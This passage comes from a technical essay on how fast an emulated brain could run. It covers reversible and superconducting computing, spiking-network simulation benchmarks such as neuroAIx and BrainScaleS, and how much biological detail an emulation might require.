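This holds as long as the charging time T is much longer than RC. For good chips of 1997, Frank and Knight assume a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 60 femtofarads and a supply of one volt, which makes RC 0.6 nanoseconds. Sudden charging would lose 30 femtojoules, while charging over 6 nanoseconds would lose 6 femtojoules and over 60 nanoseconds 0.6 femtojoules.

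To discharge the wire, the supply lowers its voltage just as gradually and takes the charge back. A resonant circuit, in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, can hold the energy until the next tick.

The supply can only do this if it starts at the same voltage as the wire, so the chip must still have the information needed to determine whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. A reversible computer keeps that information. After a calculation, it copies the answer and then runs the steps in reverse, returning each wire to its starting state. It never merges two possible states into one, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to those steps.

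### Why the saving shrinks with speed

In gradual charging, as with friction in a fast erasure, the heat from each step is proportional to 1/T, where T is the time the step takes. The power consumption of a reversible mind therefore grows as the square of its speed S, whereas that of a conventional mind grows in proportion to S.

Suppose a reversible machine needs 20 microwatts to run a mind at human pace, a millionth of the 20 watts a conventional machine needs.

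| S | Conventional machine | Reversible machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 W | 20 microwatts |
| 1,000 | 20 kW | 20 W |
| 1,000,000 | 20 MW | 20 MW |

At a millionfold speedup, the reversible machine no longer has an advantage. Its heat grows as S² and the permitted area shrinks as 1/S², so the joint limit on S depends on the fourth root of the power at human pace instead of the cube root. With the same cooling and the fastest axons, the reversible machine could reach a speedup of about 220,000, compared with 140,000 for the conventional one, so a millionfold power saving at human pace raises the maximum speed by 65%.

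Reversible computing is better suited to raising throughput. In Frank and Knight's analysis, a reversible machine ten times as wide has a thousand times as many parts but only a hundred times the area for removing heat. Each part must run about three times slower, but total operations per second still rise 316-fold. A conventional machine already limited by cooling would gain only a hundredfold from the same enlargement. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) reaches the same result with a more general argument, and *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) proves that no reversible design can scale better.

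Frank and Knight also consider simulations in which each part exchanges data only with its neighbours, as in a weather model. For a cube-shaped simulation N parts wide, if the machine can spread out freely, the time per step grows as the cube root of N on a conventional machine and as the fourth root on a reversible one. At N = 1,000 those roots are 10 and 5.6, an advantage they call "not so impressive". If the machine has to stay compact, both kinds are slower, but the reversible one slows down much less. The time per step then grows as N on the conventional machine and as the square root of N on the reversible one, or 1,000 against 32 at the same N.

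A fast mind could still benefit from gradual charging at moderate speedups. If a very simple simulated neuron takes 20 clock ticks per one-millisecond step, each tick at S = 1,000 can last 50 nanoseconds. That is 150 times longer than a tick of a 3 GHz processor, which leaves plenty of time to charge gradually. At S = 100,000, each tick can last only half a nanosecond.

How thick a reversible machine must be to outperform a conventional one depends on its parts. Frank and Knight estimate that a machine built from reversible silicon circuits would need about 200 layers, or 0.2 millimetres, to do more computation per unit of area than the conventional chips of 1997. It would have to be four times as thick as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to outperform conventional parts operating at the Landauer limit, and it would collapse under its own gravity. A reversible machine made of Drexler's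 proposed molecular rods could outperform them at a thickness of 2.8 micrometres, but nobody has built one.

### Frank's case and Wolpert's doubts

Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that physicists know of no fundamental limit on how far the trade-off between energy and speed can improve. The heat per step may always rise with speed, but better devices could make it rise from a far lower starting point. In 1997, Frank and Knight calculated that a reversible silicon gate produces hundreds of billions of times as much entropy as a proposed device called helical logic running at the same speed. Helical logic would move single electrons along coiled paths at a temperature of one kelvin.

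Frank also argued that the field's potential has barely been tested. Researchers had spent tens of millions of dollars on it over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing. Frank expected the transition to take decades even after someone solved the basic problems.

One of those problems is that reversible programs can require extra work. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, found a way to make any program reversible without slowing it down much, but the reversible version needs memory that grows with the number of steps. A later method of his uses less memory but takes more time. Frank and Knight calculate that, with this later method, a program that takes one minute on an ordinary processor of the 1990s would take about a year.

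Simulations of reversible physical systems avoid this overhead, but a brain is not reversible. A neuron's membrane leaks, so its voltage gradually loses all trace of earlier inputs. A simulation of the neuron has to either erase the information about those inputs or keep storing it.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute argues that a reversible computer has to be returned to its initial state before it can be used again. That means erasing the original input and everything the computer stored along the way, which he says "wipes out any energy savings". According to Wolpert, physicists who now study the thermodynamics of computing regard reversible logic as a non-starter.

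Wolpert's objection is strong against a computer that saves a record of every step and then erases it, but much weaker against Bennett's method, in which the computer removes its intermediate results by running backwards. Only the input and the answer then remain to be erased, and these can be tiny compared with the calculation.

By a rough estimate, the same could be true of a simulated brain. Suppose a machine with 86 billion neurons erases 32 bits per neuron in every one-millisecond step and reverses all its other operations. At the Landauer limit, those erasures would take about 8 microwatts at human pace, or 8 watts at S = 1,000,000. Real erasures would use more energy, especially fast ones. Reversing the intermediate operations would roughly double the number of operations, but other circuits could do this while the mind continued. Energy losses in the circuits are therefore likely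 to limit a fast reversible mind well before unavoidable erasure does.

### The first reversible chips

The British company Vaire, where Frank now works, has built a test chip called Ice River. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity many computations need. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* puts the saving at about 30% compared with a regular chip doing the same computation.

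Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, with data moving through the chip at 500 MHz. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by what Ice River used, the adding circuit saved 29% of the energy, in line with the *Science News* figure, and the capacitors saved 44%.

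Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the resonator, which recycles the energy, and had kept the logic simple. The company's second chip is meant to compete with conventional ones in speed and size as well as power. Vaire expects all computing to be reversible within 15 years.

Ice River shows that a silicon chip can recover useful amounts of energy at hundreds of millions of cycles per second. The gain for a fast mind is small so far, since a 30% energy saving raises the joint limit by about 13%. Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz in production. If all of the adding circuit's remaining losses grew in proportion to speed, doubling its frequency would double its energy per operation, to more than a conventional circuit uses. Vaire will therefore need better circuits to keep its present advantage.

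### Superconducting and optical links

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so a superconducting wire loses almost no energy. Frank told Open Philanthropy that signals can travel through superconducting circuits as tiny units of magnetic flux, quickly and with little loss. Frank and Knight describe a type of superconducting logic that runs at more than 100 GHz and may use as little as 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, a hundredth of what a modern transistor uses.

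Refrigeration cancels most of that saving. The logic works at about 5 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator needs 59 joules of work to move one joule of heat from there to room temperature. With a perfect refrigerator, the total is 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, a little over half the transistor's figure. Real refrigerators need several times as much work.

The joint limit would hardly change either. Liquid helium can remove only about 1 W/cm² before a film of vapour insulates the surface, compared with the 100 W/cm² assumed for water. Since S depends on the ratio of q to P, the poorer cooling cancels the lower energy per operation. The main benefit for a fast mind would be the higher clock rate. Reversible superconducting logic could do better. Frank and Knight cite a design that would lose about 10⁻²⁴ joules in a one-nanosecond operation. Even including the energy for refrigeration,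 the total could stay below the room-temperature Landauer limit.

Optical links would also help, because they use most of their energy at the two ends, while an electrical wire uses more energy the longer it is. This matters in a machine that has to spread out to stay cool. Suppose 86 billion neurons each fire once per second, and each spike sends a 37-bit address, just enough to identify the neuron, across the full 1.65 metres of the machine. At 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, electrical wires would use about 50 watts at human pace, more than twice the 20 watts allowed for everything else. Including that energy lowers the joint limit from 140,000 to about 76,000. Most of the brain's connections are short, so the real reduction would be smaller, and optical links between distant parts could avoid much of it.

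## Simulating networks of neurons faster than real time

The fastest digital simulation of a realistic piece of brain tissue runs 20 times faster than real time. Switching speed, signal delay and heat would allow an ideal machine to run far faster. Real machines are slower mainly because they need several microseconds to compute each small time step, and a second of brain activity contains thousands of steps.

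Researchers usually report speed as a real-time factor, which is clock time divided by the biological time simulated. S is one divided by this factor, so a factor of 0.05 means S = 20.

### One update of a simulated network

Most large simulations use a very simple model neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage V changes according to

dV/dt = (E − V + RI) / τ,

where E is the resting voltage, R the resistance of the cell membrane, I the incoming current and τ the membrane's time constant, typically 10 milliseconds. Without input, V drifts back to E. Each arriving spike adds to I, which then fades. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and the program resets V and holds it there for a moment.

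The program divides biological time into equal steps, often of 0.1 milliseconds, and shares the neurons among many processors. Each step has four stages:

1. Every processor calculates the new voltages and currents of its own neurons.
2. It collects the spikes of the neurons that crossed the threshold and sends them to the other processors.
3. For each spike that arrives, a processor looks up the synapses it reaches and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons.
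4. The processors wait until all of them have finished and every spike has arrived.

Spikes take time to travel, so most of these inputs belong to a later step. Simulators usually handle this by keeping a set of running totals for each neuron, one for every future step up to the longest delay, as Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) describe in *neuroAIx-Framework*. The program doesn't have to store individual spikes, because inputs that reach a neuron in the same step add up.

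Delivering the spikes is a large part of the work. A widely used test network represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) counted about 25 spikes in an average step of this network. Each spike reaches nearly 3,900 synapses, so the machine has to deliver almost 100,000 synaptic events per step. The records for these synapses are scattered through memory, and the program can't predict which ones it will need. The load also varies, and the paper reports peaks of 55 excitatory and 38 inhibitory spikes in a step, against averages of 17 and 8.

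### The time-step rule

Each update moves the simulation forward by one time step. The speedup therefore can't exceed the biological time step divided by the clock time per update:

S ≤ time step / clock time per update.

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and updates that take one nanosecond, S is at most 100,000.

| S | Clock time per 0.1 ms step | Ticks of a 3 GHz clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 µs | 300,000 |
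| 20 | 5 µs | 15,000 |
| 100 | 1 µs | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 ns | 30 |
| 100,000 | 1 ns | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 ns | 0.3 |

For very simple neurons, shortening the time step from 1 millisecond to 0.1 milliseconds lowers the limit set by today's clock rates from S = 150,000 to S = 15,000. At S = 1,000,000, a 3 GHz processor using the shorter step would have to complete about three updates in each clock tick.

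Longer time steps would make simulations faster, but they can distort the result. Kauth and colleagues explain that simulations used to advance by one millisecond at a time, but researchers now prefer 0.1 milliseconds because spikes can travel between neighbouring neurons in less than a millisecond. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, SpiNNaker, a machine built from a great many small, low-power processors, could run in real time with one-millisecond steps but had to slow down for shorter ones.

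Simulations that update neurons every 0.1 milliseconds still lose some accuracy. In *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, Zenke and Gerstner (2014) tested steps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds with a simple method of solving the equations. The neurons' average firing rates matched those in a more precise simulation at all three step lengths. The irregularity of their firing differed measurably at the two longer steps, but not at 0.01 milliseconds. If a mind depended on this irregularity, its designers would need either a more accurate method or ten times as many updates as 0.1-millisecond steps require.

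### How spike delays reduce communication

If the shortest delay between neurons on different processors is several time steps long, the processors don't have to exchange spikes after every step. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) gives the number of steps they can take between exchanges as the shortest delay divided by the time step. Zenke and Gerstner used a delay of 0.8 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so their processors exchanged spikes once every eight steps. If each exchange takes one microsecond, this raises the communication limit on S from 100 to 800.

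A processor can also take one neuron through all eight steps before starting on the next, so the neuron's data stay in fast memory.

The simulation of the square-millimetre network has to exchange spikes at every time step because a few connections are very fast. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) gives the network's shortest delay as 0.1 milliseconds, the same as the time step. Most spikes could wait longer, since delays average 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory neurons and 0.75 for inhibitory ones.

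A simulation of a whole brain could run faster if it kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip. A spike that travels 5 centimetres at 5 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps. If chips exchanged only spikes that take at least this long, they could tolerate a network delay of 10 microseconds at S = 1,000.

### Why more processors stopped helping

In 2014, Zenke and Gerstner tested how fast ordinary computers could simulate networks of 4,000 to 25,000 neurons. They used up to four machines with 16 processor cores each, connected by Ethernet. Their formula for the running time T on n cores was

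T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n.

The first term is the time for the calculation, which the cores share. The second is the delay from the rounds of messages needed to spread the spikes to every core. The brackets mean rounding up, and each doubling of the number of cores adds a round. For some ways of passing messages, the number of rounds grows with n − 1 instead, which makes the delay much longer. The third term is the time spent transferring the data.

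Suppose α is 1 second, β is 0.02 seconds and γ is 0.05 seconds for each second of biological time. One core then runs in real time, and 32 cores take 0.18 seconds, which makes S about 5.6. Going to 64 cores saves 0.016 seconds of calculation but adds 0.02 seconds for another round of messages, so the simulation runs slightly slower.

On a single machine, the smallest network ran about ten times faster on many cores than on one, but the gains stopped at 12 of the 16 cores. Zenke and Gerstner's own program, Auryn, slowed down when they spread that network over four machines. The 25,000-neuron network never ran more than about five times faster than real time.

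Besides the messages between machines, the time spent delivering spikes within each machine also limited the speed. It stopped falling as cores were added, probably because the cores were competing for access to memory. Zenke and Gerstner concluded that running much faster than ten times real time would take special hardware.

Cremonesi and Schürmann later modelled larger clusters and found similar bottlenecks. Memory access was often the main limit within a machine. Across large clusters, the main limit was the delay of each message, never the network's bandwidth.

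### The race to simulate a square millimetre of cortex

The square-millimetre network dates from 2014, when simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. It became a standard benchmark because it was the first to include all the neurons and local synapses under a square millimetre of cortex. Larger networks need more hardware, but their neurons each have only moderately more synapses.

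*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. The table lists some of them, plus two later results from *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | S | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 4,400 nJ |
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes | 0.4 | 9,900 nJ |
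| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 0.5 | 470 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 | 600 nJ |
| 2021 | Two server nodes | 1.9 | 480 nJ |
| 2022 | IBM cluster of FPGAs | 4 | 284 nJ |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 | 48 nJ |
| 2024 | One newer FPGA | 1.3 | 21 nJ |
| 2026 | NeuroRing, two FPGAs | 1.2 | 73 nJ |

In 2018, every machine ran slower than real time, by factors of about 2 to 20. SpiNNaker reached real time a year later on the same type of chip. In the old software, each core updated its own neurons and handled every spike sent to them. Rhodes and colleagues divided these jobs among different cores, so that the machine could finish each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation within 0.1 milliseconds, even during bursts of activity. They ran it at this speed for 12 hours at a time.

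neuroAIx, the cluster built by Kauth and colleagues, takes 5 microseconds per step. It has dedicated circuits for updating neurons, and it starts fetching synapse data from memory before they are needed. Extra links between distant boards reduce the number of hops a spike has to make. Senk and colleagues note that ordinary processors take longer than neuroAIx's whole step just to exchange spikes between machines.

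No later digital result for this network seems to be faster. Al Hafiz and Podobas still listed neuroAIx as the fastest in April 2026. *FPGAFly* (October 2026), which describes simulating a fruit fly's 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, gave the same real-time factor of 0.05 for neuroAIx in its comparison of earlier systems.

The benchmark tests speed on a realistic workload and, fairly loosely, accuracy. A simulation passes if its firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between its neurons match a reference. The network does not have to perform a task.

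NeuroRing shows that doubling the hardware can fall well short of doubling the speed, even with only two chips. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran a half-size version of the network on one FPGA and then on two. The second FPGA made the simulation 1.43 times faster but raised the energy per synaptic event from 49 to 84 nanojoules. On a supercomputer, going from one node to two made the same network run only 1.19 times faster.

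### What stands in the way of a hundredfold speedup

At S = 100, each 0.1-millisecond step must finish in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues put the delay at 5 microseconds for an older InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers, and at about 0.5 microseconds for a modern one. Even the modern network's delay would take up half the step, before any time spent on calculation. A message between two GPUs in the same rack takes 0.79 microseconds, which would limit S to about 127 if the GPUs exchanged spikes at every step.

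Putting the whole network on one GPU avoids these messages but leaves another delay. GPU programs consist of short routines that the main processor launches one after another, and each launch took at least 2.5 microseconds in measurements on one machine. GeNN, the program behind the RTX 4090 result in the table, launches four routines per step. At that rate, the launches take at least 10 microseconds per step, which limits S to about 10. Programmers could reduce this delay by combining the routines, but they would still have to make sure every neuron had finished one step before the next began.

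Faster simulation also requires more memory bandwidth. NeuroRing stores each synapse in 8 bytes. At nearly 100,000 synaptic events per step, a machine simulating one square millimetre of cortex at S = 100 would read about 770 gigabytes per second.

Senk and colleagues nevertheless consider S = 100 plausible for special hardware. They reason that halving the width of a chip's features makes room for four times as many transistors, which could make a highly parallel simulation four times faster. By this rule, neuroAIx would need features of about 12.5 nanometres instead of 28 to become five times faster, and the RTX 4090 already uses a 5-nanometre process. They think it would be hard to reach even S = 10 on ordinary processors and GPUs without much better algorithms.

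The rule is reasonable for calculation but less so for communication, since smaller transistors don't shorten the cables between boards. Senk and colleagues accept that a suitable communication network is critical. The easiest way to reach S = 100 may be to fit the whole circuit on one or a few chips, but that wouldn't work for an entire brain.

### Analogue neurons at 10,000 times the speed of life

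BrainScaleS-1, a machine at Heidelberg University, gives each simulated neuron its own analogue circuit. The circuit's voltage follows nearly the same equations as a real neuron's, but its electrical properties make it respond about 10,000 times faster. The machine needs no time steps because the voltage changes continuously in the circuit instead of being calculated, and all the neurons run at once. Only the spikes are sent as digital pulses.

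The machine consists of 384 chips on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres wide, with about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used it to run a version of the square-millimetre network, and a year of the network's activity took 53 minutes.

Schmidt and colleagues had to cut the network from about 80,000 neurons to 7,712, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million, to fit it on the wafer. Each circuit has too few inputs to represent a cortical neuron, so several must be combined to represent one, and the wafer has limited room for wiring. The remaining neurons had about 300 inputs each instead of nearly 3,900, so the team strengthened the synapses to compensate. They also slowed the synapses' response and replaced the original type of synapse with one the hardware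 could reproduce.

Analogue circuits are also less exact than digital ones. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), an account of how the machine was assembled and tested, describes variation between circuits and failed components as unavoidable. The reduced network's firing rates were comparable to those in a digital simulation of the same network, but the individual neurons didn't behave identically. Such differences may be acceptable for studying the general behaviour of tissue, but an emulation of a particular person would have to preserve much more detail.

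The speed also excludes the time to set up the machine and read the results. The first setup takes about a minute. After that, it takes about 10 seconds to change the inputs and synapse strengths and simulate 10 seconds of biological time, so the effective speedup for short experiments is only about 1.

Much of BrainScaleS's speed advantage over neuroAIx comes from running a small network. Its speedup over real time, S, is 500 times that of neuroAIx, but it processes only about 8.5 times as many synaptic events per second (162 billion compared with 19 billion).

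Schmidt and colleagues stress that the speed doesn't depend on the size of the network. This holds within a wafer, but a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2.3 million wafers at 43 million synapses each. Laid flat in a square, they would be about 270 metres wide. At S = 10,000, signal delay limits a machine to 22.5 metres if it has to match the fastest axons, or 450 metres for typical long-range ones. Stacking the wafers or using newer technology would help, since the chips use a manufacturing process from 1999. But at this speed a one-millisecond spike delay lasts only 100 nanoseconds, and a single pass through a modern network switch can take longer.

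### Energy per synaptic event

A machine's total energy use divided by the number of synaptic events is a rough measure of its efficiency. neuroAIx, the fastest digital system, uses 48 nanojoules per event, and the single FPGA of 2024 uses 21. For BrainScaleS, Schmidt and colleagues give an upper limit of 12 nanojoules, based on the most power the whole system could draw. Senk and colleagues cite a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain. BrainScaleS therefore uses up to 16,000 times as much energy per event as the highest estimate for the brain, and up to 630,000 times the lowest.

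These figures aren't perfectly comparable. Senk and colleagues recommend measuring all the power drawn from the wall socket, whereas Al Hafiz and Podobas measured only the FPGA boards. The method can make a large difference. Early estimates for the IBM cluster, based on manufacturers' worst-case data, came to 783 nanojoules, but a later measurement gave 284.

Faster systems have generally used less energy per event, partly because a machine that finishes sooner draws its idle power for less time. But adding hardware to a system can increase both its speed and its energy use per event. When Kurth and colleagues used two server nodes instead of one, S rose from 1.5 to 1.9 and the energy per event rose from 330 to 480 nanojoules.

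The next table scales these figures up to a brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The last column gives the combined limit from heat and signal delay for a flat machine, assuming 100 W/cm² and the fastest axons.

| System | Energy per event | Power at human pace | Highest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuroAIx | 48 nJ | 4.8 MW | 2,200 |
| One FPGA, 2024 | 21 nJ | 2.1 MW | 2,900 |
| BrainScaleS | 12 nJ | 1.2 MW | 3,500 |
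| Brain | 19–760 fJ | 2–76 W | – |

At neuroAIx's efficiency, simulating a brain at S = 2,200 would take more than 10 gigawatts. Simulating one at S = 20 would still take about 100 megawatts and 3.6 million FPGA boards. Those boards would all have to meet the same timing schedule that 35 boards meet now.

### Larger networks and synapses that learn

Larger simulations have been much slower. Végh (2019), in *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks*, quotes a statement from the 2018 SpiNNaker comparison that supercomputers needed tens of minutes to simulate one second of biological time. That is on the order of a thousand times slower than real time.

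In *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (2022), Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues simulated 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses on 32 GPUs. The model represents one square millimetre from each of 32 areas of a monkey's cortex. The human brain has about 21,000 times as many neurons as the model. The simulation ran 2.4 to 3.1 times faster on the GPUs than on ordinary processors, depending on the network's activity, but in 2025 Senk and colleagues still described simulations of this model as far from real time.

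Some simulations save memory by generating each synapse from a formula whenever a spike uses it, instead of storing it. The formula gives the same result every time. This allowed another team to fit the whole macaque model on one GPU. *FPGAFly* lists an even larger example, in which a single FPGA simulated between 20 million and 2.6 billion neurons in real time, using one-millisecond steps and connections that followed a pattern.

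These methods don't suit a mind that learns. As Tiddia and colleagues point out, the simulation has to store any synapse that changes, because a fixed formula can't reproduce its new strength. An emulation would have the same problem even before it learned anything, since a particular brain's connections don't follow a simple formula.

Learning also adds work to each step. In a common model, a synapse grows stronger if its input spike comes just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it comes just after, so the program has to keep a fading record of each neuron's recent spikes. When a neuron fires, the program may also have to find and update thousands of incoming synapses, whereas a simulation without learning only reads the outgoing ones.

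Zenke and Gerstner found that adding learning made the simulation on a single core take about 2.5 times as long in Auryn and 3.5 times as long in NEST, another widely used program. Learning also made the work less even across processors, because those whose neurons fired more had more synapses to update while the others waited. If learning slowed neuroAIx by the same factors, its S would fall from 20 to between 6 and 8.

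Most of the published speeds, including those for BrainScaleS, come from runs with fixed synapses. The BrainScaleS hardware has circuits at each synapse that can support learning. Schmidt and colleagues expect its advantage over digital machines to be much greater when the synapses change, because those circuits would all work at the same time.

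## How much biological detail must be simulated

The simulations that run faster than real time treat a neuron as a single point whose voltage leaks away over time. A real neuron is a branching cell full of ion channels, enzymes and genes, and neuroscientists don't agree on how much of this detail a simulation needs to think like the brain it copies. Finer detail slows a simulation because it requires shorter time steps and more computation in each step.

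### Why a brain is harder to speed up than a program

An emulator can run an old computer game on a modern machine by copying the bits in the original computer's memory and the rules for changing them. It can ignore the voltages in the original chips, because engineers designed those chips so that small voltage changes don't alter the bits. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this scale separation. It allows a simulation to reproduce large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so a simulation of them has to include the small scale too.

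Nobody designed the brain, so it may have no level below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects.

Brain processes also span about 20 orders of magnitude in time. The fastest chemical bonds vibrate in about 10 femtoseconds, a spike lasts about a millisecond, and learning continues for days. These processes run at the same time and affect one another, since electrical activity changes a cell's chemistry, which changes the strength of its synapses and therefore its later activity.

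A simulation can update slow processes less often than fast ones, so its shortest time step depends on the fastest process it must include.

### Speed ceilings at each level

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. The table groups the most relevant ones and shows the result of the time-step rule for each, first with every update taking one microsecond and then with every update taking one nanosecond. A message between GPUs in the same rack takes about a microsecond. In a nanosecond, a signal at half the speed of light could just cross a brain-sized machine.

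| What the simulation follows | Time step | Highest S at 1 µs per update | Highest S at 1 ns per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 1 ms | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Branched neurons with ion channels | 0.1 ms | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chemical concentrations in each part of a cell | 0.1 ms | 100 | 100,000 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 1 µs | 1 | 1,000 |
| Individual molecules | 1 fs | one billionth | one millionth |

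At a workshop for the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Two thought coarser models might be enough. Two others thought early emulations might have to include the states or positions of protein complexes.

The amount of arithmetic grows even faster than the time step shrinks. The next table gives the roadmap's estimates of the arithmetic needed to simulate a human brain at normal speed, and the power this would take at 10¹³ operations per joule, the efficiency of chips in early 2025. It also gives the combined speed limit from heat and signal delay for a flat machine cooled at 100 W/cm², with the fastest axons.

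| What the simulation follows | Operations per second | Power at human pace | Highest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 100 kW | 8,000 |
| Branched neurons with ion channels | 10²² | 1 GW | 370 |
| Concentrations of metabolites | 10²⁵ | 1,000 GW | 37 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ W | 0.8 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 10³⁰ W | 0.00004 |

If simulating a mind requires modeling the ion channels throughout its neurons' branches, today's technology would limit the speedup to a few hundred times at most, whether the bottleneck is messages or heat. Running at that speed would take hundreds of gigawatts.

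There is some reason to think the most detailed levels are unnecessary. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard operations per second. The estimates for cell chemistry are more than a thousand times higher, so the brain can't be doing that many useful operations of this kind. This isn't proof, because the brain doesn't have to work through standard operations. A chemical reaction uses very little energy, but a computer may need thousands of operations to imitate it.

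### Simple spiking neurons

In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do, which is an easier goal than copying a particular brain. The main argument is that a process inside a cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second, and Carlsmith's estimate allows roughly one to a hundred operations for each. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

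If simulating a brain at human pace took 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would use 100 watts, and the limit set by heat and signal delay would rise to about 80,000 times human pace. At 10²¹ operations per second, the limit would be 800 times human pace.

Carlsmith's figures are lower than the roadmap's largely because he counts fewer synapse updates. The roadmap's 10¹⁸ corresponds to updating 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, whereas Carlsmith counts only synapses that receive a spike. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that this event-driven approach could reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude.

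Updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it would do less for serial speed. In Sandberg and Bostrom's example, a neuron has 10,000 synapses whose inputs each fire once a second. A spike reaches it every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so it needs an update about as often as in a simulation with fixed 0.1-millisecond steps.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second per neuron, depending on whether each neuron is modeled as a single point or as five parts. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and heat and signal delay would limit the speedup to roughly 11,000 to 27,000 times.

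Memory is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. The roadmap allows 8,000 terabytes for a spiking human brain, which would fill the main memory of 100,000 H100 GPUs and wouldn't fit in El Capitan, a supercomputer with about 5,400 terabytes. The gap between arithmetic and memory is likely to widen. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures in which peak arithmetic speed grows by a factor of 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. At those rates, arithmetic would become 243 times faster in a decade and the links only about five times faster.

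The simplest neuron models may leave out too much. In a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, the basic integrate-and-fire model reproduced only 3 of the features seen in real neurons, which include firing in bursts. Izhikevich's own model reproduced 21, and it took 13 operations to simulate a millisecond, compared with 5 for the basic model. A better description of a neuron's firing can therefore require little extra computation, provided that what happens in the neuron's branches doesn't matter.

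### Branched neurons with ion channels

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, and the place where they arrive can affect how the cell responds. Detailed models divide the branches into short pieces called compartments, each with its own voltage. Along an unbranched stretch, the voltage of compartment j changes according to

C dVⱼ/dt = (Vⱼ₋₁ − Vⱼ)/R + (Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ)/R − Iⱼ,

where C is the compartment's capacitance, R the resistance between neighbours and Iⱼ the current leaving through the membrane. That current depends on the ion channels. In the standard model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, the current through the sodium channels is

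I = g m³h (V − E).

Here g is the conductance with every channel open, E is the voltage at which the current stops, and m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Because m and h change with the voltage, the program has to solve further equations for them. Izhikevich estimated that the simulation takes 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment.

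The number of operations per second depends heavily on the number of compartments per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10,000, about one for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues use five for their more complex case, because two to five may be enough to capture the main interactions between the dendrites and the cell body. They accept that highly detailed models could need hundreds. This choice accounts for much of the gap between 10²² and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

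Extra processors are also harder to use, because the compartments of a neuron affect one another within every step, and processors that share a neuron have to exchange data constantly. Cremonesi and Schürmann cite work showing that splitting one neuron across processor cores is efficient only up to a limited number of cores. If each neuron stays on one core, that core has to compute all of the neuron's compartments before the next step can begin.

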